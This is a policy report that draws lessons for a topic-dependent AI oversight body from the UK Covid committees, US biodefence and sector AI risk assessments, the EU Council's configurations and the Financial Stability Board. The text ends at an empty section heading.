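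In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, Hallett (2025) concluded that the UK's "lead government department" system was "fatally flawed" as a way of responding to Covid-19. The system puts one department in charge of each type of emergency, and pandemics belonged to the health department. The Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, therefore chaired the first meetings on the virus of COBR, the government's emergency committee, in January and February 2020. But a pandemic also affects schools, transport and the economy, and a single department has limited ability to direct policy across the government, as NHS Providers (2024) noted in a summary of the Inquiry's first report. Hancock told the Inquiry that his department was doing things that other departments or the centre of government should have done. Hallett concluded that the Prime Minister, Boris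 Johnson, should have been chairing COBR by 18 February, but he did not start until early March.

COBR could invite any department it wanted, so the main problem in those weeks was authority. The one real gap in its membership was the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which run their own health services. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the Inquiry recommended inviting them to take part in COBR in future emergencies of this scale. It also reports the Inquiry's estimate that delay may have caused more than 20,000 deaths. Ministers had also underestimated the threat, so the design of the committees was only one reason for the delay.

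By March, officials worried that COBR could not manage the whole response. Helen MacNamara, the Deputy Cabinet Secretary, described concerns about "the wrong people being in the room". On 16 March, the government set up four ministerial groups that could take collective decisions, covering health care, public services, the economy and international issues. These groups resembled the preset configurations of a body whose membership changes by topic, and their problems were clear within weeks.

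The groups' remits overlapped because a pandemic doesn't divide into four subjects, so they duplicated work and strayed into each other's areas. Ministers also chaired the groups that were supposed to scrutinise their own departments. Hancock chaired the health group, which left little opportunity to question the health department's capacity to deliver ventilators and protective equipment. Michael Gove, then a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, agreed that this risked letting a department "mark its own homework".

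The change also cut a line of communication, because SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, had reported to COBR. Patrick Vallance, the Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Inquiry that it was less clear how the scientists' advice reached the four new groups. A body with changing membership could easily make the same mistake if its advisers report to one line-up rather than to the whole body.

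At the end of May, the government replaced the four groups with two Cabinet committees, Covid-S for strategy and Covid-O for operations. Gove usually chaired Covid-O. Hancock and the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, attended, and other ministers came according to the agenda. Covid-O's membership therefore changed by topic too, but it had core members, a chair from outside the departments under scrutiny and authority to decide on the Cabinet's behalf. Hallett found that the committees worked better than the groups. The comparison is a little unfair, since the government knew far more about the virus by the summer, but Hallett's criticisms of the four groups are specific enough to be convincing.

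MacNamara thought that the smaller committees lost "the richness of the balancing arguments" that other departments would have brought. When Covid-O decided on England's second lockdown, the Cabinet learned of the decision only a few hours before the public. MacNamara also told the Inquiry that few women took part in decisions, and that the government gave little thought to what lockdowns would do to victims of domestic abuse. Inviting ministers by agenda item might not have fixed this, because somebody has to realise that lockdowns affect domestic abuse before anyone can add it to the agenda.

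The Scottish and Welsh governments made different choices. In Scotland, senior ministers and advisers held informal meetings known as Gold Command and took no formal minutes. The Inquiry found it difficult to establish who had attended and why, as one would expect of a group with no rules on membership. The Welsh Cabinet opened its meetings to every minister and deputy minister from 23 March 2020. Hallett found it effective and inclusive, and identified only two occasions when the First Minister had to settle a disagreement. This is evidence that a large, fixed membership can work in an emergency, although Wales has a much smaller government and a good decision process does not prove that the decisions saved lives.

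In Northern Ireland, more than 800 civil servants had trained for emergency work while the government prepared for a "no deal" exit from the EU. But nobody had a duty to fill the posts in the pandemic hub, and by 17 March just one person had volunteered to run it. The hub did not open until 26 March.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office lead the response to emergencies affecting the whole of society, replacing the lead-department system. Ministers rejected this, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. However, the UK government (2026) has made two committees the default in a crisis, one for strategy and one for operations. It has also decided in advance who from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland may attend SAGE. Their chief scientific advisers can observe from the start of any emergency,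 their chief medical officers will be invited if public health is involved, and their chief veterinary officers if animal health is. The UK's Chief Scientific Adviser decides who may participate fully and who only observes. SAGE's rules now closely resemble those of a body whose membership changes by topic, although SAGE only gives advice.

### Biodefence, where everyone had a seat

Biological threats include natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, so they involve health, farming, defence and policing. In 2018, the US government created a Biodefense Steering Committee for these threats. The health secretary chaired it, and eight agencies had permanent seats, including the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Homeland Security. Other agencies could join by invitation, and the Treasury, Labor and Energy Departments had accepted by January 2020.

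The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *National Biodefense Strategy* on 19 February 2020, shortly before Covid-19 shut down much of the country. The report found that the committee's members were unsure how it would make decisions, especially if filling a gap meant moving resources from one agency to another. There were no clear rules on who would make such decisions or enforce them. The report did not say that anyone was missing from the committee.

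That August, the team of officials working under the committee adopted a procedure in which members would propose priorities, discuss them and take a weighted vote, and the secretaries on the steering committee would review and approve the results. GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendation on decision-making. But the procedure's results were only recommendations, which could not compel an agency to give up money. Many agencies had also told the health department that they had too few staff for the work, and the department never produced the staffing plan GAO had asked for.

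In 2022, the White House issued a new strategy and took over leadership. The old team ceased to exist, and GAO closed two of its recommendations because the health department no longer had the authority to carry them out. In a later review, GAO found that agencies were writing response plans and holding exercises together, but did not routinely monitor the results together. So one agency could discover a weakness in an exercise without the others learning from it.

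The White House can only lead if it has the staff to do so. By the end of President Biden's term, up to 30 people there worked on biological security, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a 2026 Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. After President Trump returned to office in 2025, the team shrank so much that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The small group that filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from the research organisation Rand. The administration also removed all staff from the White House pandemic office, and revived it only when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026.

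Most of this comes from former officials who spoke anonymously, so the details are hard to check. A White House official called the Biden-era policy inadequate and said the administration was strengthening it, but did not answer questions about staffing. Some of the work was visibly late. Trump had ordered a revised policy on screening buyers of genetic material by August 2025, and more than a year later it had not appeared.

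There are signs of renewed interest, such as a series of briefings on biological risk between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. But a rule about which agencies attend would not have protected biodefence from these cuts. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* recommends putting the national security adviser in charge, hiring more staff and updating the strategy, none of which would bring another agency into the discussions.

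### Seventeen assessments of AI risk

Agencies can agree under the right conditions. The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, each with at least one lead agency. In 2023, a council of 30 departments and agencies reviewed those divisions and agreed on what to recommend to the President, the first such consensus since the government set up the sectors in 2013, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. CISA is praising a process it helped to run, and the final memorandum kept all 16 sectors, so few agencies can have lost much. But the council had a clear question and a President who could adopt its answer, and the biodefence committee had neither when it came to moving resources.

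Those lead agencies soon made the first broad attempt to assess AI risk sector by sector. An executive order of October 2023 gave them 90 days to report on the risks of AI in their sectors, in coordination with CISA. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked the assessments against six basic steps.

| Step | Assessments that fully completed it |
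|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 of 17 |
| List how the sector uses AI | 17 of 17 |
| Identify the risks, including how likely they are | 0 of 17 |
| Rate the level of each risk | 0 of 17 |
| List ways to reduce the risks | 16 of 17 |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 of 17 |

The agencies described their own fields well but did a poor job of measuring risk, and only one assessment estimated how likely any of its risks were. This matters for cross-sector risk because nobody can compare a danger to hospitals with a danger to the power grid if neither has a likelihood or a rating.

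The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the lack of data on a fast-changing technology. GAO also blamed the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, which had not asked for likelihoods, ratings or a match between risks and remedies in its template. So the right agencies took part, and one agency was there to combine their results, but the results did not fit together. CISA did use the assessments to produce a cross-sector analysis, which GAO said profiled how sectors were using AI and the patterns in its adoption. That information is useful but does not show which risk to deal with first.

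A new template in August 2024 filled most of the gaps and asked about cross-sector risks, but still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. The department promised to fix this by 31 March 2025. Trump then revoked the order that had required the assessments, and in March 2025 another order led the department to pause its wider work on critical infrastructure while officials reviewed the policy. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected by 31 March 2027, two years late. The warnings about Mythos reached banks and hospitals before this work was finished.

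The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes how CISA still coordinates the 16 sectors and delegates some of them to other agencies. The partnerships with industry are voluntary. A body whose membership changes by topic could use this structure to decide whom to invite, but it would still need a common way of rating risks and someone required to keep the ratings up to date.

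### AI agents in banks

In September 2026, a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. The federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, such as comparing accounts and then moving a customer's money.

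The banking agencies may have had a sensible reason. Guidance written for today's agents could be out of date within a year, and banks must still operate safely whatever tools they use. But banks have less guidance on what their supervisors expect of AI agents, and people could easily mistake a gap left by every agency for a considered judgement that the risk is small.

Every authority with power over banks took part in this choice. The case resembles the table row where several authorities have the power and none uses it, except that here they appear to have left agentic AI out of the guidance deliberately. A seat for the attorneys general would have let them object earlier, and they might have brought customer complaints that bank supervisors don't see. But the federal agencies could still have left agentic AI out. Congress could instead require those agencies to explain, by a set date,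 how their existing rules apply to AI agents.

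## How does the Council of the EU change its membership by topic?

Governments have sent different ministers to the Council of the EU for different topics since the late 1950s. The Council passes EU laws, in most fields jointly with the European Parliament. It does not supervise companies, so it is unlikely to oversee AI models, but it has already faced many of the problems that an AI oversight body with changing membership would have.

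### One Council, ten line-ups

The EU's treaties create a single Council that meets in different configurations. They name two of these, General Affairs and Foreign Affairs. The European Council, a separate body in which heads of state or government meet, sets the list of other configurations by qualified majority under Article 236 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Adding a configuration therefore doesn't require a new treaty, but a group of ministers can't create one for itself.

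The *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009) lists ten configurations. Eight of them cover economic and financial affairs; justice and home affairs; employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs; competitiveness; transport, telecommunications and energy; agriculture and fisheries; environment; and education, youth, culture and sport. Each government decides who represents it. It can send several ministers to one meeting as full members, and the chair groups related agenda items so that each minister can come for the relevant part. According to the Council's *Council meetings explained*, representatives can be ministers or state secretaries, and they can commit their governments and vote.

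A government's vote carries the same weight whichever minister casts it. Most laws need a qualified majority of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In the 2024 figures, Germany counted for 18.72% of the population and Malta for 0.12%, whether they sent a farm minister or a finance minister. Some decisions, including most on foreign policy, need unanimity instead, and on a few matters certain states have no vote. Those differences depend on the treaty article behind the decision, not on which configuration meets.

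The minister who attends changes with the topic, but every member state keeps its seat. Poland can vote on both fishing and patents, and its fisheries minister can speak for the Polish government on either. By contrast, a sector regulator without a seat at a meeting has nobody there to speak or vote for it.

One government chairs every configuration except Foreign Affairs for six months at a time, and a single secretariat serves them all, which gives the Council continuity across topics. Six months is too short to pass most laws, so each group of three successive governments shares an 18-month programme.

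### From eight configurations to 22, then down to ten

At first, only foreign ministers attended the Council. They soon began to invite colleagues to help or replace them, and transport and agriculture ministers were among the first to get their own meetings, according to *Coordinating Sectoral Policymaking* (Steunenberg, 2003). The paper uses the EU's official bulletins to trace which configurations of ministers met between 1958 and 2002.

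| Year | Configurations | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–71 | 8 | Ministers for fields such as farming and transport had begun to meet separately |
| 1996 | 22 | The EU had gained new powers and was passing more laws |
| 2000 | 16 | Ministers merged several configurations after a summit in Helsinki |
| 2002 | 9 | A summit in Seville merged more, ahead of the EU's enlargement |
| 2009 | 10 | The Lisbon Treaty separated foreign affairs from general affairs |

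In *Operation of the Council with an enlarged Union in prospect* (Council of the European Union, 1999), a working party under the Council's secretary-general, Jürgen Trumpf, argued for cutting the number of Council configurations. Once a configuration exists, it comes under pressure to meet every six months, even if it has nothing to decide. Its ministers then want a result to show the press, so they adopt unnecessary declarations. The working party also found that agendas overlapped. Ministers for industry, finance and the internal market could all take up help for small businesses, each with different aims.

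The foreign ministers had already tried to control the growth in 1988 and again in 1992 by insisting on approving any new configuration in advance, but the number still reached 22 a few years later. It fell only after heads of government agreed on a maximum of 15 at Helsinki in December 1999, as the Irish parliament heard that month (Oireachtas, 1999). Ministers settled on 16 the following April, according to Agence Europe's *Specialised Council formations go from 22 to 16* (2000). Steunenberg counts the 16 as the General Affairs Council and 15 others, which may explain the difference.

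The European Council (2002) cut the list of Council configurations to nine at Seville, to make the Council more efficient before an unprecedented number of countries joined the EU. Secretary-General Javier Solana had also suggested splitting the foreign ministers' configuration in two, one for foreign policy and one for questions that cut across policies. Agence Europe reported that some foreign ministers did not want to give up their wide powers, so the summit kept one configuration and only had it meet separately on the two areas. The Lisbon Treaty made the split seven years later.

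Cutting the number of configurations changed less than it appears to. Health ministers lost their own configuration but still meet as part of a larger one. Gillissen's *Internal Reform of the Council* describes what happened when the development aid configuration joined the foreign ministers'. Some charities feared that development aid would lose influence. Development ministers still met twice a year, with perhaps less time but better-focused agendas, and found it easier to connect aid with trade and migration. Gillissen was a Council official, so this is an insider's view, but it suggests that a topic can keep its specialists without keeping its own configuration.

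### Coreper and the work before the meeting

Before ministers see a proposal, officials from every member state review it in a working party. It then goes to Coreper, the Committee of Permanent Representatives, which consists of the states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies. They live in Brussels and meet every week.

Coreper has two parts. The ambassadors sit in Part 2, which prepares the meetings on general affairs, foreign affairs, finance, and justice and home affairs. Their deputies sit in Part 1, which prepares the rest, including health and telecommunications. Members of both parts speak for their whole government, whatever the subject. If farm ministers are about to agree to something that finance ministers oppose, someone is most likely to notice the conflict in Coreper.

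When Coreper reaches agreement, the proposal goes on the ministers' agenda as an "A item", which they approve without debate. "B items" need discussion. According to the Council, A items make up around two-thirds of a typical agenda. The choice of ministers therefore matters mostly for the other third, while permanent officials who do not change with the topic settle much of the rest.

The rules require Coreper to examine every Council agenda item in advance unless Coreper decides otherwise. But by 1999, specialist committees had found ways around this requirement. The Council's 1999 report records that the agriculture committee sent its drafts straight to the farm ministers, and that the main finance committee rarely showed its drafts to Coreper. Their members knew their own ministers well and regarded Coreper as a club of diplomats with little to add, and some committees had developed a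 club spirit of their own. An AI oversight body whose membership changes by topic could easily have the same problem, because bank specialists who work together every month will tend to trust each other more than they trust a general secretariat.

### The General Affairs Council and its five minutes

The treaties also give the General Affairs Council the job of keeping the other configurations' work consistent. Its members are mostly ministers for EU affairs. It handles subjects that don't belong to a single sector, such as the EU's long-term budget and the admission of new countries. But it does not rank above the other configurations, so it cannot overrule the finance or farm ministers.

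Attempts to make it a real coordinator have mostly failed. In 1975, Italy, which then held the chair, introduced a monthly report to foreign ministers on what the other configurations were doing. Ministers soon dropped the report. Belgium revived it in 2001, but foreign ministers spent no more than five minutes on it on average, according to Gillissen.

The ministers' lack of interest is understandable. A foreign minister who attends one day a month has to deal with other departments' business in detail, and usually has no authority at home to settle a quarrel between, say, the finance and environment ministries. The 1999 working party concluded that the prime ministers should arbitrate any disputes, and that the General Affairs Council should do the preparatory work.

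The General Affairs Council has done better at preparing summits. From late 2002, it worked through a draft agenda in the weeks before each one. In Gillissen's example, ministers agreed before the October 2002 summit on enlargement how to calculate the new members' budget positions, so the heads of government did not have to.

The Lisbon Treaty was supposed to strengthen the General Affairs Council by separating it from foreign policy. In the Elcano Royal Institute's *The Role of the General Affairs Council Revisited*, the political scientist Ignacio Molina assessed the first 18 months of this arrangement. He thought the General Affairs Council had probably secured a minimum of consistency among the other configurations but had failed as a strategic coordinator. He blamed the Council's division by department, its six-month rotation of chairs and the foreign ministers' limited interest in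 most of the agenda. He recommended sending ministers for EU affairs who are close to their prime ministers. In 2019, the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, was still recommending a bigger role for the General Affairs Council.

### Joint meetings

In the 1970s, the Council tried handling questions that fell to two configurations in joint "jumbo" meetings, which brought foreign ministers together with the ministers for a particular sector. Gillissen calls these meetings relatively cumbersome and points out that they went against the reason for dividing the Council. The 1999 working party found them "not very productive" and wanted to rule them out once the EU had 25 or more members.

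Part of the trouble was size, since two ministers from each of 27 states would make 54 people at the table, not counting officials. A joint meeting of five financial regulators and four health regulators would be far smaller, so the Council's experience is only weak evidence against joint configurations for AI. The working party's alternative seems useful at any size. Specialists from each field would give their views, and one forum would take the final decision with all of those views in mind.

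### Software patents on a fisheries agenda

Because the Council is legally one institution, any configuration can adopt any act. Farm ministers can approve a banking law if it reaches them as an A item, so a law that everyone has accepted need not wait months for the right ministers to meet again. In 2004, the practice ran into trouble over a draft directive on patents for inventions that use computers.

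Competitiveness ministers reached a political agreement on the draft directive in May 2004. Critics feared it would allow patents on ordinary software and hurt small developers, and in November Poland announced it could no longer support the text. New voting weights had also just taken effect. According to Pinsent Masons' *Patents directive disrupted by Polish withdrawal*, a campaign group calculated that the directive's supporters were now 16 votes short of a qualified majority.

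The Netherlands chaired the Council until the end of December 2004 and wanted to finish the software patents directive by then. EDRi's *Council ready to adopt Common Position on Soft-Pats* (2004) reported that environment or farm ministers would probably adopt it because theirs were the last meetings of the year. EDRi is a digital rights group that was campaigning against the directive. The Dutch did put it on the agenda of the agriculture and fisheries meeting of 21 December as an A item, but neither group of ministers adopted it.

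Poland sent its secretary of state for science and information technology to the farm ministers' meeting, where he asked for more time on the software patent directive. The Dutch, who chaired the Council, had added the directive to the agenda at the last minute, so one state's request was enough to remove it, according to Agence Europe's *Vote on patenting of software is postponed* (2004). Luxembourg, which chaired next, scheduled the directive for another farm and fisheries meeting on 24 January 2005. Poland was still working out its final position and objected again, so the directive came off the agenda.

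In March, competitiveness ministers adopted the text without a debate, despite objections from Denmark and others. The European Parliament rejected it that July by 648 votes to 14.

The Dutch seem to have chosen the meeting for its date, although the choice looks like forum shopping. Farm ministers did not especially favor software patents, and they would not have discussed the text anyway. Opponents worried, with good reason, that a formality would finalize an agreement that might have lost its majority since May.

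Poland could stop this because it had a seat at the fisheries meeting and could fill it with a technology official. In a body whose member institutions change by topic, a regulator that objects to an item might be absent from the meeting that approves it. Such a body could keep the convenience of the Council's rule only if it sent every agenda to all its members and let any absent member call for a debate.

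### Do ministers who meet by topic make policies that fit together?

Steunenberg used a simple mathematical model of what happens when each group of ministers decides policy on its own subject. The model has energy ministers and environment ministers, and each group has an ideal policy in both fields. Ministers like an outcome less the farther it is from their ideal.

As a made-up example of how the model works, suppose energy policy is scored from 0 to 10, with 10 the most favourable to production, and environmental policy from 0 to 10, with 10 the strictest. Energy ministers want 10 on energy and 0 on the environment, and environment ministers want the reverse. If each group controls its own subject, both policies end up at 10. Each group gets what it wanted in its own field and the opposite in the other, which leaves it 10 points from its ideal. A compromise of 5 on both would leave each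 group about 7.1 points away (the square root of 5² + 5²). Both groups would prefer the compromise, but neither can reach it alone.

In a national cabinet, the two ministers would have to bargain with each other and with the prime minister, but in Brussels each meets colleagues who want much the same thing. Steunenberg suggests this is why sector ministers like to take policy to the EU. AI oversight could have a similar problem, because a finance configuration made up only of bank regulators may settle on rules for a model that suit banks but cause problems for hospitals.

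In Steunenberg's model, coordination while officials are still drafting a proposal, as in Coreper, corrected the problem better than later action by the General Affairs Council. Review by the European Council was also rather effective, though Steunenberg doubted that it suits a democratic system in which parliament is supposed to be the main lawmaker.

The model assumes that ministers in the same field want similar things and that each group has sole control of its subject. Steunenberg expects the main conclusions to hold if ministers' views differ a little. A bigger weakness is that a minister in the Council represents a government, which may have already agreed on a position among its ministries. A cabinet committee made Poland's decision on software patents, and the Polish farm minister's own opinion hardly mattered. But some governments coordinate their ministries badly, and the model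 probably describes them better.

Observers of the real Council were also critical. In a 1997 book that Steunenberg quotes, Fiona Hayes-Renshaw and Helen Wallace called coordination between configurations "very hit-and-miss". The European Parliament (2001) warned that new specialist configurations were endangering the coherence of EU policy. Parliament had a reason to be harsh because it competes with the Council for power, but the Council's own working party had reached much the same view two years earlier. These critics knew the institution well, but their judgements don't measure how often its laws conflict, and the Council had many more configurations then than it does now.

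The model's results match the insiders' finding that the Council's coherence depends heavily on officials who see every file early, and this agreement is fairly persuasive. An AI oversight body whose membership changes by topic would need something similar. Sector regulators need it even more than ministers do, because regulators have no cabinet at home to settle their disagreements.

### Where AI files go

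The Council treated the AI Act as a telecommunications file. Telecommunications ministers agreed the Council's negotiating position in December 2022 and adopted the final law on 21 May 2024. But the Act also covers credit scoring, medical devices and the use of facial recognition by police, which are matters for finance, health and interior ministries. Those ministries had to make their case mainly within their own governments, as each government decided its negotiators' instructions.

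In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules. The Council of the European Union lists simplification among the General Affairs Council's subjects, so the amendment fit both the telecommunications configuration, because of its content, and General Affairs, because of its purpose. Each state's vote would carry the same weight in either configuration, but the choice can change which ministry takes the lead in each capital. A ministry that has to help technology companies grow may see the Act's burdens differently from one that coordinates EU policy in general.

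A fault in a single general-purpose model could reach the Council by several paths if governments wanted new laws to deal with it.

| Where the problem appears | Configuration that would probably take it | Who would prepare the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's mortgage assistant | Economic and financial affairs | Ambassadors (Coreper Part 2) |
| A hospital's note-taker | Employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs | Deputies (Coreper Part 1) |
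| Criminals' use of the model to break into computers | Justice and home affairs | Ambassadors (Coreper Part 2) |
| The AI Act's rules for the model | Transport, telecommunications and energy | Deputies (Coreper Part 1) |

The bank's problem and the hospital's would go to different halves of Coreper. An ambassador and a deputy from the same country work in the same office, so they could easily discuss the two problems, but someone would first have to realise that both came from one model. Ministers and ambassadors are unlikely to find that out themselves and would depend on the bodies that deal with the AI Act from day to day, such as the AI Office and the European AI Board, in which the member states have seats.

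## How does the Financial Stability Board bring different authorities together?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that looks for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinates what national authorities do about them. A country's finance ministry, central bank and market regulator can each have a seat, whereas in the Council of the EU each country has one seat, whichever minister fills it. The FSB is separate from the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which has only US members. Several writers have proposed copying the FSB for AI.

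### Who belongs and who decides

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 on the recommendation of Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank (FSB, 2018). The G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil, replaced the forum with the FSB in April 2009, during the financial crisis.

Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), members can be national authorities responsible for financial stability, international institutions such as the International Monetary Fund, or bodies that write international standards. One of these standard-setters is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the rules on how much capital banks should hold. A country's number of seats depends on the size of its economy, the activity of its financial markets and how it organises financial oversight. The United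 States has three member authorities (the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission), while Singapore has one, which is both its central bank and its financial supervisor.

All the members meet in the plenary, the only part of the FSB that can take decisions. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* page lists 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions in the plenary, plus 14 from international institutions and standard-setters. A country with several seats can send people who know different parts of the financial system, but it gets no extra votes because the plenary decides by consensus.

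| Part of the FSB | Who takes part | Does the line-up change with the topic? |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | All members | No, but the chair can invite guests |
| Steering Committee | Members the plenary picks for a balance of regions and types of authority | No |
| Four standing committees, on vulnerabilities, supervision, implementation and budget | Mostly plenary representatives, picked with each committee's task in mind | Yes, from one committee to another |
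| Working groups | Members and, if useful, outsiders | Yes, for each group |

A country can also send an authority that is not a member of the FSB to a standing committee. The United States, for example, could send the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which winds up failed banks but is not on the charter's list of members.

At the Financial Stability Board, the people who study a question change with the topic, but the same plenary approves the answer. This greatly reduces the benefit of forum shopping, because a bank lobby that got its question into a friendly working group would still have to get the result past every finance ministry and central bank in the plenary. However, one determined member can hold up a decision.

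The FSB's leadership is less diverse than its membership. The chair, Andrew Bailey, is the governor of the Bank of England, and officials from the central banks of Canada, the United States, Japan and Switzerland chair the four standing committees. The secretariat has only 40 people, most of them on loan from member authorities, so the members do much of the work themselves.

### Promises that other members check

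The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB became an association under Swiss law in 2013, and its articles of association also state that its decisions are not binding (FSB, 2013). Members can withdraw from an activity or decision that conflicts with their own laws or policies. This would be hard to arrange differently, because a central bank governor who agrees to a reform at an FSB meeting usually cannot pass the law it requires at home.

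Instead, members commit to adopting international standards, having their progress monitored and undergoing regular peer reviews, in which officials from other members assess what a country has done. A review can cover one country or compare all members on one subject. In 2026, for example, reviewers looked at Türkiye's rules on crypto-assets, and separately at whether members could lend to a large bank while winding it up. The FSB publishes the results and reports regularly to the G20's finance ministers and heads of government.

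The Financial Stability Board's main penalty for members that don't adopt agreed reforms is publicity. This works best on officials who care what their foreign colleagues think, and least well when a parliament is blocking the reform, because legislators rarely read peer reviews of bank rules.

### A better record on large banks than on funds

South Africa, which chaired the G20 in 2025, asked the FSB to examine how well it monitors agreed reforms. The FSB appointed Randal Quarles as external chair of the review, but he had chaired the FSB itself until 2021, and the rest of his small team came from its plenary. The interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), is therefore close to a self-assessment. This makes its criticisms more credible, because the team had good reason to be gentle.

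| Reform | What members had done by late 2025 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives that firms trade privately, such as AIG's swaps | Largely complete, with far more trades passing through clearing houses | Fuller use of the data that firms now report |
| Winding up very large banks | Rules on the debt that can absorb a bank's losses, and crisis groups for each bank | Funding for a bank during the process, and some legal powers |
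| Basel III, the rules on bank capital | Partly in force | Full adoption, after nearly two decades |
| Finance outside banks | Uneven progress | Protection against sudden withdrawals from some investment funds, and data on the lending of securities |

The work on derivatives directly addresses the problem at AIG. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and collects collateral from both, so a seller of swaps can no longer take on huge obligations without setting anything aside. The FSB's final progress report in 2026 found the rules largely in place, according to a summary on the FSB's *Publications* page. *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*, an article in the trade publication *PostTrade 360*, gives a less positive account of plans for winding up failing firms, describing progress across three financial sectors as "evident but uneven".

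Quarles found that implementation had slowed or stalled in recent years. The FSB (2026) acknowledged the slowdown in its annual report and promised to look for the causes. A second report, in October 2026, examined whether the FSB designs its policies in a way that helps members carry them out. Every member had agreed to the recommendations, since the plenary works by consensus, but this evidently did more to produce an agreed text than to get members to act on it.

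The gap between banks and the rest of finance probably has something to do with the number of firms. The FSB's 2026 list of banks whose failure could harm the global system has 29 members, each with a home supervisor that has strong powers. Investment funds are far more numerous, and their supervisors often have weaker powers. In AI, a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so an international body might keep track of them as the FSB does with large banks. The businesses that build products on those models are much more like the funds.

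### Groups that watch one firm

The FSB sets guidelines for the supervisory colleges of international banks. The supervisor from a bank's home country normally chairs the college, and supervisors from countries where the bank has large operations attend, so membership depends on where the bank does business. Members share information and plan joint work, but each keeps its own powers.

Authorities that work together regularly may still act separately in an emergency, as they did with Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer. On 28 September 2008, the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments jointly agreed to put €11.2 billion into the company. Within a week, the Dutch government had bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, and Belgium was arranging to sell most of the remaining bank to BNP Paribas of France. A Basel Committee group that studied the case in 2010 found that the Dutch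 and Belgian supervisors had a long-standing relationship and shared information, but judged the situation differently and did not feel the same urgency. No authority was missing from the discussion, but each government had its own depositors and taxpayers to protect, and the quickest way to do so was to take the part of the bank on its own territory.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the FSB's members agreed to add crisis management groups for the largest banks. Unlike colleges of supervisors, these groups include central banks, finance ministries and the authorities that wind up banks or insure deposits. A country's authorities belong if the bank's operations there matter to winding up the whole bank. The members meet in calm periods to write a plan for winding up the bank, and sign agreements on what information they will share.

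Credit Suisse was a major test of this cooperation. Swiss, American and British authorities had spent years preparing a plan under which the bank's creditors would bear its losses and the bank would continue under new ownership. When customers withdrew their money in March 2023, the Swiss government instead pushed through a takeover by its rival UBS for 3 billion Swiss francs, with public support. In its review that October, the FSB argued that the plan had been a workable alternative to the takeover. It also called for better communication with authorities outside the core of the crisis group.

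That reading is generous but not unreasonable. The foreign authorities knew the plan and the people, and the takeover did not lead to a scramble for assets like the one at Fortis. But the government did not trust the plan enough to use it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry in 2024 mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also criticised Swiss authorities for sharing information poorly among themselves, including in meetings without minutes. An international group cannot make up for that, because it depends on what each country's authorities tell one another.

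The case also showed that Switzerland had no law in force that let the state guarantee emergency lending to a bank of this size. It had to create the power by decree during the crisis. Three years later, few FSB members had arranged public funding in advance that could credibly meet the needs of a large failing bank, according to the review summarised on the FSB's *Press* page. The weakness was well known by then, but governments were not obliged to fix it.

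### Joint examination teams for technology suppliers

Banks rely on outside technology companies, which bank supervisors often could not inspect. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European authorities designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector. They consider how much harm its failure would do, which financial firms depend on it and how easily those firms could switch suppliers.

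One of the EU's three financial authorities (banking, insurance or securities markets) then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It works through a joint examination team with staff from all three authorities and from the national supervisors of the financial firms that use the supplier. A national cybersecurity authority and an authority from the country where the supplier is based can also join voluntarily. The team's membership therefore depends on which firms use the supplier, under rules that lawmakers set in advance.

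The lead overseer can demand documents, inspect premises, and charge a supplier that refuses to cooperate a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. The overseer can only recommend changes to the supplier's practices, but if the supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. This indirect power is strong because the supervisors already control the banks. Health authorities could use the same method if they had similar power over what hospitals buy.

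The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks reach AI models through a cloud company, so the absence of specialist AI developers matters less than it might seem. An examination team could ask the cloud company how it manages the models it sells, but would have a harder time finding out how the developer trained or tested them.

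The voluntary seat for a cybersecurity authority is the only part of the arrangement that extends beyond finance. Such an authority may also oversee the supplier's services to hospitals and power companies, so its staff could notice when a fault at a bank also affects those customers. But a health regulator has no seat, and the team's job is to protect financial firms.

### What the FSB has done about AI

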